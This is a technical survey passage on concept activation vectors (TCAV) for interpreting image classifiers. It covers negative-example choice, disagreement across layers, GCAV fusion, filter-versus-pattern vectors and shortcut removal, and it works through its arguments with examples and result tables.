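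The contrast is misleading when the concept examples and the negative examples come from different kinds of sources. In the table, the vector for "striped" responds as strongly to close-ups as to stripes. A vector for "dotted", learned from close-ups of dotted cloth, would also respond to close-ups, and its cosine with the "striped" vector would be 0.39. If a class score rises for close-ups, both concepts will seem to matter to that class. Captum's zebra tutorial also contrasts texture images with ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its vectors may well respond to close-ups too.

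Having stripes in some of the random photographs harms the direction less. If a share $p$ of them contains stripes and resembles the concept examples, the difference of means is $1 - p$ times the vector that clean negative examples would give. The vector is shorter but points the same way, although sampling error affects it more.

**Labelled absences** remove those accidental examples of the concept. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) and *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) both use them as negative examples. The second paper studies chest X-rays and contrasts scans labelled with a condition, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with scans that lack the label. The resulting vector covers everything that separates the two groups of patients, so if those with enlarged hearts are older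 or more often have fluid in their lungs, it can reflect that too. The X-ray study adds the vector to a scan's encoding, or subtracts it, to draw exaggerated and reduced versions of the condition. Any such differences could therefore appear in the pictures as if they were part of the condition.

Taking both sets from the same class removes one source of these differences. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this for vectors that represent a confounder, a feature that a network uses as a shortcut. If the images with and without the confounder are both representative of the class, the features that define the class don't help to separate them and shouldn't affect the vector. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) similarly requires each concept set to contain the same number of images from every class. Neither approach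 works for a concept that always accompanies its class, such as stripes on zebras, because an analyst can't find enough images of the class without the concept.

Using **a rival concept** as the negative set produces what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. They proposed it because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have similar vectors. Training one against the other removes what they share and leaves the difference in colour. With more than two concepts, the negative set for each combines the examples of all the others, so stripes are contrasted with a pool of dots and mesh. They used relative CAVs for many of their results, including the finding that stripes matter for "zebra".

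Relative CAVs are useful for ranking concepts, but *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) warns that they don't establish whether a concept matters to the model at all. Suppose stripes slightly lower a class score and dots lower it a lot, so the gradient is (−0.1, −0.5, 0). The relative CAV for stripes against dots, (1, −1, 0), has a sensitivity score of 0.4, so stripes appear to raise the class score when they only lower it less than dots do.

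The arithmetic also forces a winner. If there are three concepts with equally many examples and each vector is a difference of means, then

$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \Big( \mu_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \mu_j \Big) = 0$$

The three sensitivity scores for any image therefore add up to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one concept raises the class score and at least one lowers it, even if the class is unrelated to all of them. With only two concepts, one vector is the opposite of the other, so the second TCAV score adds no evidence. If the first is 0.8, the second must be 0.2, as long as no sensitivity score is zero.

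**Matched pairs** come closest to testing the concept by itself. Ideally, the two images in a pair differ only in that concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this is rarely possible with real images. For example, a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually differ in style and stroke width as well. The paper therefore pairs images with different values of the concept to minimize the total distance between their embeddings, the network's internal representations of them. This method assumes that images with similar embeddings are also similar in everything except the concept.

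Such pairs are useful for studying how the change varies between images, but pairing alone doesn't improve a difference of means, because the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two averages however the images are paired. To change the vector, an analyst has to discard images that have no close partner, but the closest pairs may be the ones in which the concept is least visible. Editing the concept into or out of an image avoids the search for partners, but the edit may alter other features too.

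**Masks of other concepts** can serve as negative examples, which makes it possible to build many vectors automatically. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to find them in the images. They compute each concept's vector as the difference between the mean activations for 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts from randomly selected classes. In convolutional networks, they mask the layers so that activations come only from inside the segment. Because both sets consist of segments, the vector is less affected by the background and by the difference between details and whole scenes.

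One test measures how quickly a class probability rises as the most important pixels are restored to an image. Explanations built from these vectors scored 59.2, compared with 57.0 for explanations from vectors built as in Visual-TCAV, an earlier method that uses whole images. The two sets of vectors differed in their concept examples as well as their negative examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative set.

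The meaning of a ConEx vector depends on which other concepts are in the pool. Elisha and colleagues describe a stricter option that excludes negative concepts whose average embedding is similar to the target's, and they report consistently better concept quality with it. But similar negative examples make a vector specific. Suppose one unit responds to yellow and another to beaks, and "yellow beak" has the mean (1, 1). If half the negative segments show black beaks and the rest show neither feature, their mean is (0, 0.5) and the vector is (1, 0.5), mostly yellow. Without the black beaks, the vector is (1, 1) and responds to any beak as strongly as to any yellow object. *ConEx* measures quality partly by the cosine between the vector and new segments that show the concept. Here the cosine would rise from 0.95 to 1, although the vector has become worse at distinguishing yellow beaks from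 black ones.

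## Why different layers give different answers

After choosing the concept examples and negative examples, the analyst has to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues define a CAV within the activations of a single layer, so "striped" has a separate vector and TCAV score in each layer. The choice hardly matters if the scores agree, as they did for stripes in Captum's zebra tutorial. In other cases, the score is above the random baseline in one layer and below it in the next.

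### When two vectors have the same effect

Nicolson and colleagues give a strict definition of what it would mean for vectors in two layers to represent the same thing. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into the activations of a later one. A vector $v_1$ in the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ in the later layer are consistent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a$$

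Adding $v_1$ early then has exactly the same effect on the output as adding $v_2$ later. They prove that non-zero vectors can satisfy this only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is periodic in $v_1$, meaning that $g(a + v_1) = g(a)$. A short calculation is enough to see why. If $f$ has this form, then $f(a + v_1) - f(a) = Mv_1$ whatever $a$ is, so $v_2 = Mv_1$ works. Conversely, if a consistent pair exists, choose a matrix $M$ that maps $v_1$ to $v_2$. Then $f(a) - Ma$ doesn't change when $a$ moves by $v_1$, which makes it periodic.

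A linear $f$ always meets the condition, but it can fail for a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose $v_1 = 1$. Adding $v_1$ to $a = 2$ raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding it to $a = -2$ gives an input of −1, so the output stays at 0. The condition would therefore require $v_2$ to be both 1 and 0.

Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that a network would be periodic in exactly the direction of a CAV. But a constant function is also periodic, so $g$ can meet the condition by staying constant along $v_1$, however it bends in other directions. The network then only has to be linear along $v_1$. For a ReLU layer, this means every unit the step changes must be active on all inputs or inactive on all of them. With thousands of units and varied photographs, at least one of those units will almost certainly be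 active on some photographs and inactive on others.

To measure how badly real CAVs fail, Nicolson and colleagues computed the consistency error, the length of the difference between $f(a + v_1)$ and $f(a) + v_2$. They scaled each vector to about 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer. With a normal CAV as $v_1$, they compared several choices of $v_2$:

- a normal CAV for the same concept in the later layer;
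- an optimised vector, which gradient descent adjusts to make the error as small as possible;
- a projected vector, $f(v_1)$, which would have no error if the network preserved vector addition;
- random CAVs and random directions, as upper baselines.

For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50, the normal CAVs had a lower error than the random baselines but a higher one than the optimised vectors. The CAVs in the two layers are therefore related, though the usual training doesn't find the best match. The optimised vectors were optimised to match the change that $v_1$ produces, so their remaining error reflects how much that change varies from image to image. Adjusting the length of $v_2$ reduced the error only slightly.

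### Opposite scores in neighbouring layers

Agreement between TCAV scores requires much less than strict consistency. The sensitivity score uses only a tiny step, and the TCAV score keeps only its sign. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the rest of the network after each layer, so that $h_1(a) = h_2(f(a))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla h_1(a) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(f(a)) \cdot J_f(a)\,v_1$$

where $J_f(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $a$. The later layer's CAV gives the same sign for an image if $v_2$ and $J_f(a)\,v_1$ both raise the class score or both lower it. Many vectors can do that without matching.

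Scores from different layers can still contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues tested shape concepts on the class "solid red squares" in the Elements dataset. The score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. The rule for this class doesn't involve crosses, so the positive influence is harder to defend.

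In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAV for "striped" had an accuracy above 96% in every layer tested. The score in a late layer suggested that stripes make both "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while the scores in earlier layers gave no evidence that either class was sensitive to stripes. Common sense doesn't settle which layer to believe, because the late layer's result seems right for tigers but wrong for leopards, which have spots.

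Such contradictions can arise even when both vectors are perfectly accurate. Suppose a layer has two units, followed by a ReLU on each. All the concept and negative examples have positive activations, with means of (2, 2) and (1, 1). The ReLUs leave these unchanged, so the difference of means is (1, 1) both before and after them. The zebra photographs have activations (2, −2) before the ReLUs and (2, 0) after. Let the zebra score be the first output minus twice the second:

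| Where the analyst computes the score | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity score with CAV (1, 1) | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLUs | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After the ReLUs | (1, −2) | −1 | 0 |

The two calculations use the same vector but measure the effects of different changes to the network. When the step is taken before the ReLUs, the second unit is so far below zero that a tiny step can't activate it, so its gradient is 0. A step taken after the ReLUs raises the second unit's output directly, which lowers the zebra score.

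To find out how common disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues introduced the layer consistency score. For a concept $c$ and class $k$, it counts the layers in which the TCAV score is above the mean score of random CAVs, $\text{TCAV}_{r,k,l_i}$:

$$S = \left| \frac{2}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{TCAV}_{c,k,l_i} > \text{TCAV}_{r,k,l_i}\right] - 1 \right|$$

The score is 1 if all $L$ layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, the score is 0.5 if six fall on one side and two on the other.

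| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Network | Small convolutional network | Late layers of a ResNet-50 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If eight layers fell on either side at random, the mean $S$ would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance. The share of layers on the minority side is $(1 - S)/2$, which averages 8% for Elements and 7% for ImageNet. An analyst who picks one layer at random would therefore get the minority answer about one time in thirteen, but much more often for some concepts.

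The score does not account for how far each TCAV score is from the baseline. It is also meant for significant results, so it can miss a case like "striped" for tigers, where only the late layer showed an effect.

### Different aspects or poor estimates

Nicolson and colleagues speculate that vectors in different layers represent different components of the same concept. To illustrate this, they adjusted images of random noise to maximize the dot product between the activations and a CAV. For "car", early layers gave box-like shapes, and later layers gave recognizable parts of cars. If early vectors represent boxes and later ones represent cars, a class could easily be sensitive to one and not the other. But an early layer might produce simple shapes for any vector, so it would be useful to compare these images with ones made from random CAVs.

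The other explanation is that the layers hold much the same concept and the vectors are poor estimates of it. High classifier accuracy doesn't rule this out. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that a linear classifier can predict a concept accurately even when its weights don't point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

One way to separate the explanations is to change only the method of computing the vector. If the layers disagree because they hold different aspects of the concept, a better estimate shouldn't make them agree. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared SVM vectors with vectors equivalent to the difference of means, using four networks and five datasets. They measured how well each layer agreed with the penultimate one by subtracting the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores from 1. These are their results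 for a ResNet-50, from the layer nearest the output to the one farthest from it:

| Layer | Skin lesions, SVM | Skin lesions, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM | ImageNet, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| 4.1 | 0.735 | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.662 |
| 4.0 | 0.756 | 0.989 | 0.795 | 0.631 |
| 3.5 | 0.678 | 0.903 | 0.540 | 0.352 |
| 3.4 | 0.708 | 0.885 | 0.443 | 0.244 |

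The first row is a special case because only an average over positions separates layer 4.2 from the penultimate layer. This step is linear, so consistent vectors exist. The difference of means finds them automatically, because averaging activations and then applying a linear map gives the same result as applying the map first. The SVM is not guaranteed to find them, and its agreement on skin lesions was only 0.762. Averaging cannot introduce a new aspect of a concept, so the shortfall must come from errors in the estimated vectors.

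Aslam and colleagues used photographs of faces to test whether neckties raise the "not blond" score of a hair-colour classifier, as they might if the network had learned that few blond people in the dataset wear ties. In the penultimate layer of an Inception network, the SVM vectors scored 1 in every run. One averaging step earlier, where a single run can only score 0 or 1, their mean score was 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which corresponds to 16 of 30 runs scoring 1 and 14 scoring 0. Vectors computed as the difference of means scored 1 in every run in both layers.

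Farther from the output, the evidence is mixed. On skin lesions, the difference of means raised agreement in all five ResNet-50 layers and in 12 of the 15 layers tested across three networks. In a language model that classifies toxic comments, agreement rose to 1.000 in every layer, from values between 0.44 and 0.70. But two of the three concepts in that test were insults and obscenity, which are almost the same as toxicity. Agreement also doesn't make the scores correct. The skin-lesion vectors used pooled "absent" images as negative examples, so they could agree because they all reflect the presence of a feature or the diagnosis.

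On ImageNet, the difference of means lowered agreement in 9 of 15 layers. An agreement of 0.244 means that scores in the two layers were nearly opposite. Unstable vectors are an unlikely cause of the lower agreement, because the scores varied less between runs than the SVM's, with an average standard deviation of 0.047 against 0.134 for the ResNet-50. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives worse vectors on such a complex dataset. It may also have picked up close-up views along with stripes, the only concept tested, because the example images came from a texture collection.

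In the ResNet-50, though, agreement on ImageNet fell steadily with distance from the penultimate layer under both methods. The fall was less regular in the Inception network, and a DenseNet showed no clear trend, with its farthest layer agreeing about as well as its nearest. Poorly estimated vectors seem to explain much of the disagreement near the output. Earlier layers may also respond to different things, at least in the ResNet-50. The ReLU example shows another cause of disagreement that better vectors wouldn't remove.

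### Reporting several layers

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers. Their own procedure starts with layers near the end of the network, where they expect less irrelevant information and more complex concepts. They keep the layers in which the classifier reaches at least 90% accuracy and compare each concept's scores with those of random CAVs from the same layer. They leave out any layer followed only by linear steps, because each run's score in such a layer is 0 or 1.

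*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that the right layer depends on the concept and the architecture, and that earlier layers represent some concepts better. In the skin-lesion network that Nicolson and colleagues examined, classifiers for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, perhaps because those layers keep less information about position.

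Aslam and colleagues propose computing the score only in the penultimate layer and using it for all of the last five layers, which needs a single dot product and no gradients for individual images. They justify this shortcut by the agreement between layers, which is mostly above 0.75. But agreement would also average 0.75 if three concepts agreed perfectly and a fourth concept's score went from 1 to 0. On ImageNet they recommend the SVM, whose agreement in the ResNet-50 was only 0.443 at the fifth layer back.

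If the reported scores disagree across layers, the analyst often has no good way to choose between them. In the skin-lesion network, for example, classifier accuracy couldn't settle the conflicting scores for "ruler". Agreement across layers gives some reassurance, but the tests aren't independent because they share the same network and images. The medical concepts in the skin-lesion network had consistent scores across layers even though their classifiers were barely better than guessing.

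A difference between layers can also be informative. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) argues that existing concept scores aren't comparable across layers. Its method divides the variance of each layer's activations into shares for each concept, the outcome and an unexplained remainder, which always add up to 1. The paper tests two skin-cancer classifiers on images in which some melanomas had an artificial microscope lens. One classifier was trained on images where 40% of the melanomas had this lens, and the other was trained on images without it.

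The early layers of both networks encoded the lens. From the fifth-to-last layer onwards, the network trained without the lens filtered it out, while in the other network it accounted for a large share of the variance up to the output. An analyst who looked only at an early layer could have mistaken the two networks for each other. Rane and colleagues also computed CAV scores for the same layers and found only subtle and inconsistent differences. However, the share of variance doesn't measure influence, because a direction with little variance can still have a large weight in the prediction.

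### Combining the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the need to choose a layer. Their global concept activation vector (GCAV) combines the CAVs from all the selected layers. The method has several steps:

1. Train ordinary CAVs in each layer. Their experiments used 50 images per concept and ten random sets of 50.
2. Train an autoencoder for each layer, a network that compresses the CAVs to a common length and can expand them again.
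3. Align the compressed vectors. Training pulls vectors for the same concept in different layers together and pushes them away from random CAVs.
4. Fuse the aligned vectors into one. An attention network weighs the layers against each other, then averages the results.
5. Expand the fused vector back into each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual.

The fusion step has two training goals. The first is to keep the expanded vectors similar to the ones before fusion. The second, which has three times the weight, is to directly minimize the variance of the TCAV scores across layers.

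He and colleagues tested nine concept-class pairs in GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of the score across layers fell in all 27 cases, sometimes only slightly. For dots and zebras in GoogLeNet, it fell from 0.218 to 0.019. In the same network, the average score for stripes fell from 0.783 to 0.699, and the score for zigzags, which they consider irrelevant to zebras, fell further, from 0.647 to 0.503.

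The other networks didn't separate the two concepts. After fusion, stripes and zigzags both scored 0.597 in ResNet50V2, and zigzags scored higher than stripes in MobileNetV2 (0.628 against 0.600). Zigzags look a bit like stripes, so these scores may not be mistakes, but greater consistency didn't make "striped" stand out.

He and colleagues also tested whether fusion protects against tampering. They altered the images of dots so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer moved towards those of stripes, then measured how much dots seemed to matter for zebras:

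| | Attacked layer, before | Attacked layer, after | Mean of all layers, before | Mean of all layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAVs | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The fused vector changed less, which makes sense because it also uses layers that the attack didn't target. Its mean score still moved from below 0.5 to slightly above it. The test covered one concept and one class, and the attack wasn't designed to fool the fused vector. An attacker who knew about the fusion could target several layers at once.

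Lower variance is weak evidence that the layers now agree about the concept, since the training procedure rewards low variance directly. He and colleagues report variations of the method for stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet that make the effect of this reward visible:

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAVs | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| Alignment without fusion | 0.672 | 0.220 |
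| Fusion without alignment | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| Full method, variance to similarity 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| Full method, variance to similarity 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| Full method, variance to similarity 3:1 | 0.699 | 0.042 |

Alignment alone didn't reduce the spread in scores across layers. The full method barely reduced it until the variance goal had three times the weight of the similarity goal, and the mean score then dropped by about 0.14. When He and colleagues removed the similarity goal from both training stages, the scores converged to about 0.5 in every layer, so the layers agreed almost perfectly but the scores contained no information about the concept.

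The ReLU example shows how this could hide a real disagreement. The vector (1, 1) scored 1 before the ReLUs and 0 after them. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a score of 1 in both places if it becomes (1, 0), and 0 in both if it becomes (0, 1). Either rotation removes the variance, but they lead to opposite conclusions, and neither gives the vector that the examples produced.

Some evidence suggests that the fused vectors keep their meaning. He et al. mapped where each concept appears in an image, and for stripes the fused version highlighted the zebra's body, while the original also marked parts of the sky. But they show maps for only three concepts, and a map of where stripes are doesn't establish how much they affect the prediction. A stronger test would tune the fusion on some classes and measure the spread on others, or use a network in which the concept's true influence is known. Until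 such a test is done, an analyst who uses GCAV should report the original layer scores next to the fused ones.

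## What the linear classifier learns besides the concept

Even within one layer, the vector for "striped" can differ from the change that stripes make to the activations. A linear classifier finds the weights that best separate the concept examples from the negative examples, and those weights can be large even for units that stripes don't affect.

### Accurate weights, wrong sign

Suppose a layer has two units with activations

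$$a = s\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$$

where $s$ is how striped a photograph is and $e$ is how bright it is, and the two vary independently. The first unit equals $s + e$ and the second equals $e$. A classifier that used only the first unit would mistake bright photographs for striped ones. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves exactly $s$, so the best weight vector is (1, −1). The second unit gets as much weight as the first, although stripes have no effect on it.

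Researchers call such a weight vector a filter because it filters out the brightness, which they call a distractor. The pattern is the direction in which activations move as the photograph becomes more striped, which here is (1, 0). The filter and the pattern are 45 degrees apart.

If a class score has the gradient (0.2, 1), it equals $0.2(s + e) + e = 0.2s + 1.2e$, so stripes raise it slightly. The pattern gives the correct sensitivity score, 0.2. The filter gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and an analyst who used it would report that stripes lower the score. The sign is wrong because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so a step along the filter makes the photograph both more striped and darker, and the darkening has the larger effect on this class's score.

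Both vectors have general formulas. Let $\Delta$ be the difference of means, and assume that the concept examples and the negative examples have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In least-squares regression and linear discriminant analysis, the filter is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

The inverse covariance reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, and it adds weight to units that help cancel this variation. SVMs and logistic regression optimize different quantities, so their vectors can differ somewhat from this one, but they also favour directions with little unrelated variation. The pattern is

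$$p = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}$$

where $t$ is the concept label. If the labels are 0 and 1 and a share $\pi$ of the images are concept examples, the numerator is $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$ and the denominator is $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the pattern is simply the difference of means.

The filter comes from a regression that predicts the label from all units together, so each weight depends on what the other units contribute. The pattern comes from regressions that predict each unit separately from the label, so a unit that stripes don't affect gets an entry of zero, even if it would help cancel the brightness.

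### From brain recordings to concept vectors

The distinction comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train linear models on brain recordings to decode what a person is seeing or doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that the weights of such models also reflect noise and unrelated features. An electrode that picks up only eye blinks can get a large weight, because subtracting its reading removes blink noise from another electrode's signal.

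Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks, and the two-unit example follows theirs. They point out that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction. If the distractor changes direction, the filter has to turn with it. But if the pattern changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the best filter still lies along (1, −1) and only doubles in length, so the weights alone don't determine the pattern.

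Kindermans and colleagues then examined the neurons of VGG16, an image classifier, since a neuron's incoming weights also act as a filter. They estimated the part of each neuron's input that carries its signal, subtracted it, and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. They found that directions learned from data did better on this test than the neurons' own weights, and concluded that the network mostly operates with structured distractors, as in the example, rather than with noise that is equal in every direction.

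Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the original TCAV paper, which appeared in the same year but still used classifier weights as concept vectors. Pahde and colleagues later applied the distinction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*, where they call the vector computed from the pattern formula a pattern-CAV. With two labels, this vector is the familiar difference of means, so their contribution is the argument for using it and the experiments.

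### Noise, regularization and scale

The filter and the pattern are parallel when the noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between units. Weights can't cancel such noise, because no unit carries information about the noise in another. The two vectors are also parallel if the concept lies along a principal axis of the noise.

Pahde and colleagues studied what happens otherwise by simulating points in two dimensions. The concept shifted points along the first axis. Besides isotropic noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they added noise of variance 1 along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$ and varied the angle $\tau$. The difference of means stayed on the first axis, while the filter turned away from the added noise. They derived the direction that keeps the two groups equally far apart with the least variance:

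$$w \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

At 45 degrees and with very little isotropic noise, this is (1, −1), the filter from the example. They prove that logistic regression favours this direction over the true one on average, and that a hard-margin SVM, which allows no training errors, does the same given enough data.

Regularization, the penalty on large weights that most classifiers use, also changes the direction. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues compare several ways of computing a CAV. With equal numbers of concept and negative examples, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights) approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. A larger $\lambda$ therefore moves the vector from the filter towards the pattern. In the example, with $s$ equal to 0 or 1 and a normally distributed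 $e$ of variance 1, the vectors are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Vector | Angle to the pattern | Classifier accuracy | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | 100% | −0.8 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 84% | −0.3 |
| 4 | (1, −0.2) | 11° | 73% | 0 |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 6° | 71% | 0.1 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 0.2 |

The explanation changes sign at a penalty of 4, although the network and the images stay the same. The usual practice of choosing the penalty with the best held-out accuracy would lead to a penalty of zero, which gives the most misleading vector in the table. Accuracy falls as the direction improves because the classifier stops using the second unit and can no longer correct for brightness.

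The accuracies in the table follow Schnoor and colleagues' approach. It treats the classifier's output as normally distributed in each group, with means and variances that depend on the vector and the activations, and calculates how much the two distributions overlap. Their predicted error rates closely matched the measured ones on synthetic data and in a small network that classifies time series.

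The scale of each unit also affects the classifier's weights. In another simulation, Pahde and colleagues multiplied one coordinate by 1,000. This multiplies the corresponding entry of the difference of means by 1,000, but logistic regression without a penalty divides its weight by 1,000 to keep its predictions the same. So if the concept direction lies along that coordinate and sampling error has put the filter 3 degrees off, the rescaling leaves the filter almost perpendicular to the concept direction.

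Rescaling a unit can reverse an explanation even when the network's predictions don't change. In the two-unit example, if the first unit is divided by 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, the gradient becomes (0.6, 1) and the filter becomes (3, −1). The sensitivity score then changes from −0.8 to 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The pattern becomes (1/3, 0), and its score is still 0.2. Putting all units on a common scale before training the classifier makes the filter less arbitrary, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts rarely do this. In their tests on real networks, a common scale brought the filters closer to the true concept directions, but the difference of means was closer still.

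Hard-margin SVMs fitted to several random draws from the same two groups of points gave a direction that changed with the random seed and strayed further when the groups overlapped. This test exaggerates the problem somewhat, since hard-margin SVMs aren't meant for overlapping groups and analysts normally use versions that tolerate some errors.

### Alignment with known concept directions

To measure alignment in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose direction they could determine, so they added artificial ones to images. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion collection. In a set of hand X-rays for estimating children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. They also used a tool called FunnyBirds to generate synthetic birds in ten classes. A single part, such as a red wing of a particular shape,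 defined each class, and the other parts were random.

Each test image's true concept direction was taken to be the difference between its activations with and without the concept. In the FunnyBirds images, the concept was removed by replacing its defining part with a random one. The cosine similarity between a CAV and these directions was then averaged over the images.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the difference of means was significantly closer to the true directions than the SVM vector, even though the SVM better separated images with the concept from images without it. Tests with ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and with other linear classifiers, showed the same trend.

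The measure favours the difference of means almost by construction, because the paired differences average to it. It's still a sensible definition of the truth, because TCAV is supposed to describe what happens when the concept appears. But inserting a timestamp changes nothing else in the image, so the test doesn't measure error from unrelated differences between separately collected photographs.

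Pahde and colleagues also looked at which image regions mattered most for the units with the largest entries in each vector. For the timestamp, the difference of means relied mainly on units that respond to the timestamp, while the filters also gave large weights to units that respond to other things. They describe these units as noisy. In the two-unit example, though, the second unit gets its weight because it helps detect stripes, so a classifier that gives large weights to seemingly unrelated units hasn't necessarily failed.

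### The effect on TCAV scores

Another simulation used a linear model with the gradient (1, −1) and a concept in the direction (1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so the concept has no effect on the model. As Pahde and colleagues rotated the distractor, the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero, while the sensitivity along the SVM vector varied with the distractor's angle. An analyst using the SVM vector could therefore find that the concept has a positive or negative influence when it has none.

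In the FunnyBirds networks, the defining part is the only valid cue to the class, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues measured the distance $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$ in the last convolutional layer, averaged over the ten classes. The difference of means reached the maximum of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the four filters (SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso regression) did not. All five methods reached the maximum in ResNet18, where the sensitivity was positive across the entire image rather than only at the relevant part, so noise elsewhere couldn't outweigh it.

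This measure ignores sign, so it can miss the most serious error, a reversed sign. A defining part should raise the score of its class, so the correct TCAV score is 1, but a score of 0 is just as far from 0.5 and would also count as perfect. Signs did reverse for individual images. For one wing concept in VGG16, the filter's sensitivity was positive at the wing, but negative values elsewhere made the total negative. The reported distances may therefore understate the advantage of the difference of means, and a perfect distance in ResNet18 doesn't by itself mean that the signs were right.

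### Removing a shortcut from a network

Researchers also use CAVs to stop a network from relying on an artifact. One such method, Right Reason ClArC, trains the network further with an added penalty on its sensitivity to the artifact:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the network's output and $v$ is the vector for the artifact. If the vector is wrong, the penalty removes the wrong sensitivity. In the two-unit example, let the stripes be the artifact. A penalty along the filter (1, −1) pushes the two entries of the gradient to the same value $g$, which makes the class score $g(s + 2e)$, so the network still uses the stripes. A penalty along the pattern (1, 0) pushes the first entry to zero, and the score no longer depends on them.

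Pahde and colleagues corrected networks that had learned to use the timestamps or the brightening. They measured accuracy on clean test images and again after adding the artifact to every test image. Each cell gives the clean accuracy first and the accuracy with the artifact second:

| Network and images | Uncorrected | SVM vector | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin lesions | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
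| VGG16, hand X-rays | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| ResNet18, hand X-rays | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hand X-rays | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.61 |

The clearest result is for VGG16 on skin lesions. All the methods used the same penalty strength there, so the choice of vector probably explains the difference in results. The best of the four filters, from logistic regression, reached only 0.37 with the artifact. The share of the prediction that an attribution method assigns to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to 0.55 with the SVM vector.

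The results in the other rows are more mixed. The difference of means gave the best accuracy with the artifact in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet18 on X-rays, where logistic regression reached 0.74 and the difference of means 0.67. Pahde and colleagues suggest that useful features may have correlated with the artifact's direction in that case. On skin lesions, the same network lost 8 points of clean accuracy with the difference of means, so the penalty may have suppressed useful features there too. In several rows, the methods also used different penalty strengths, chosen on validation data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

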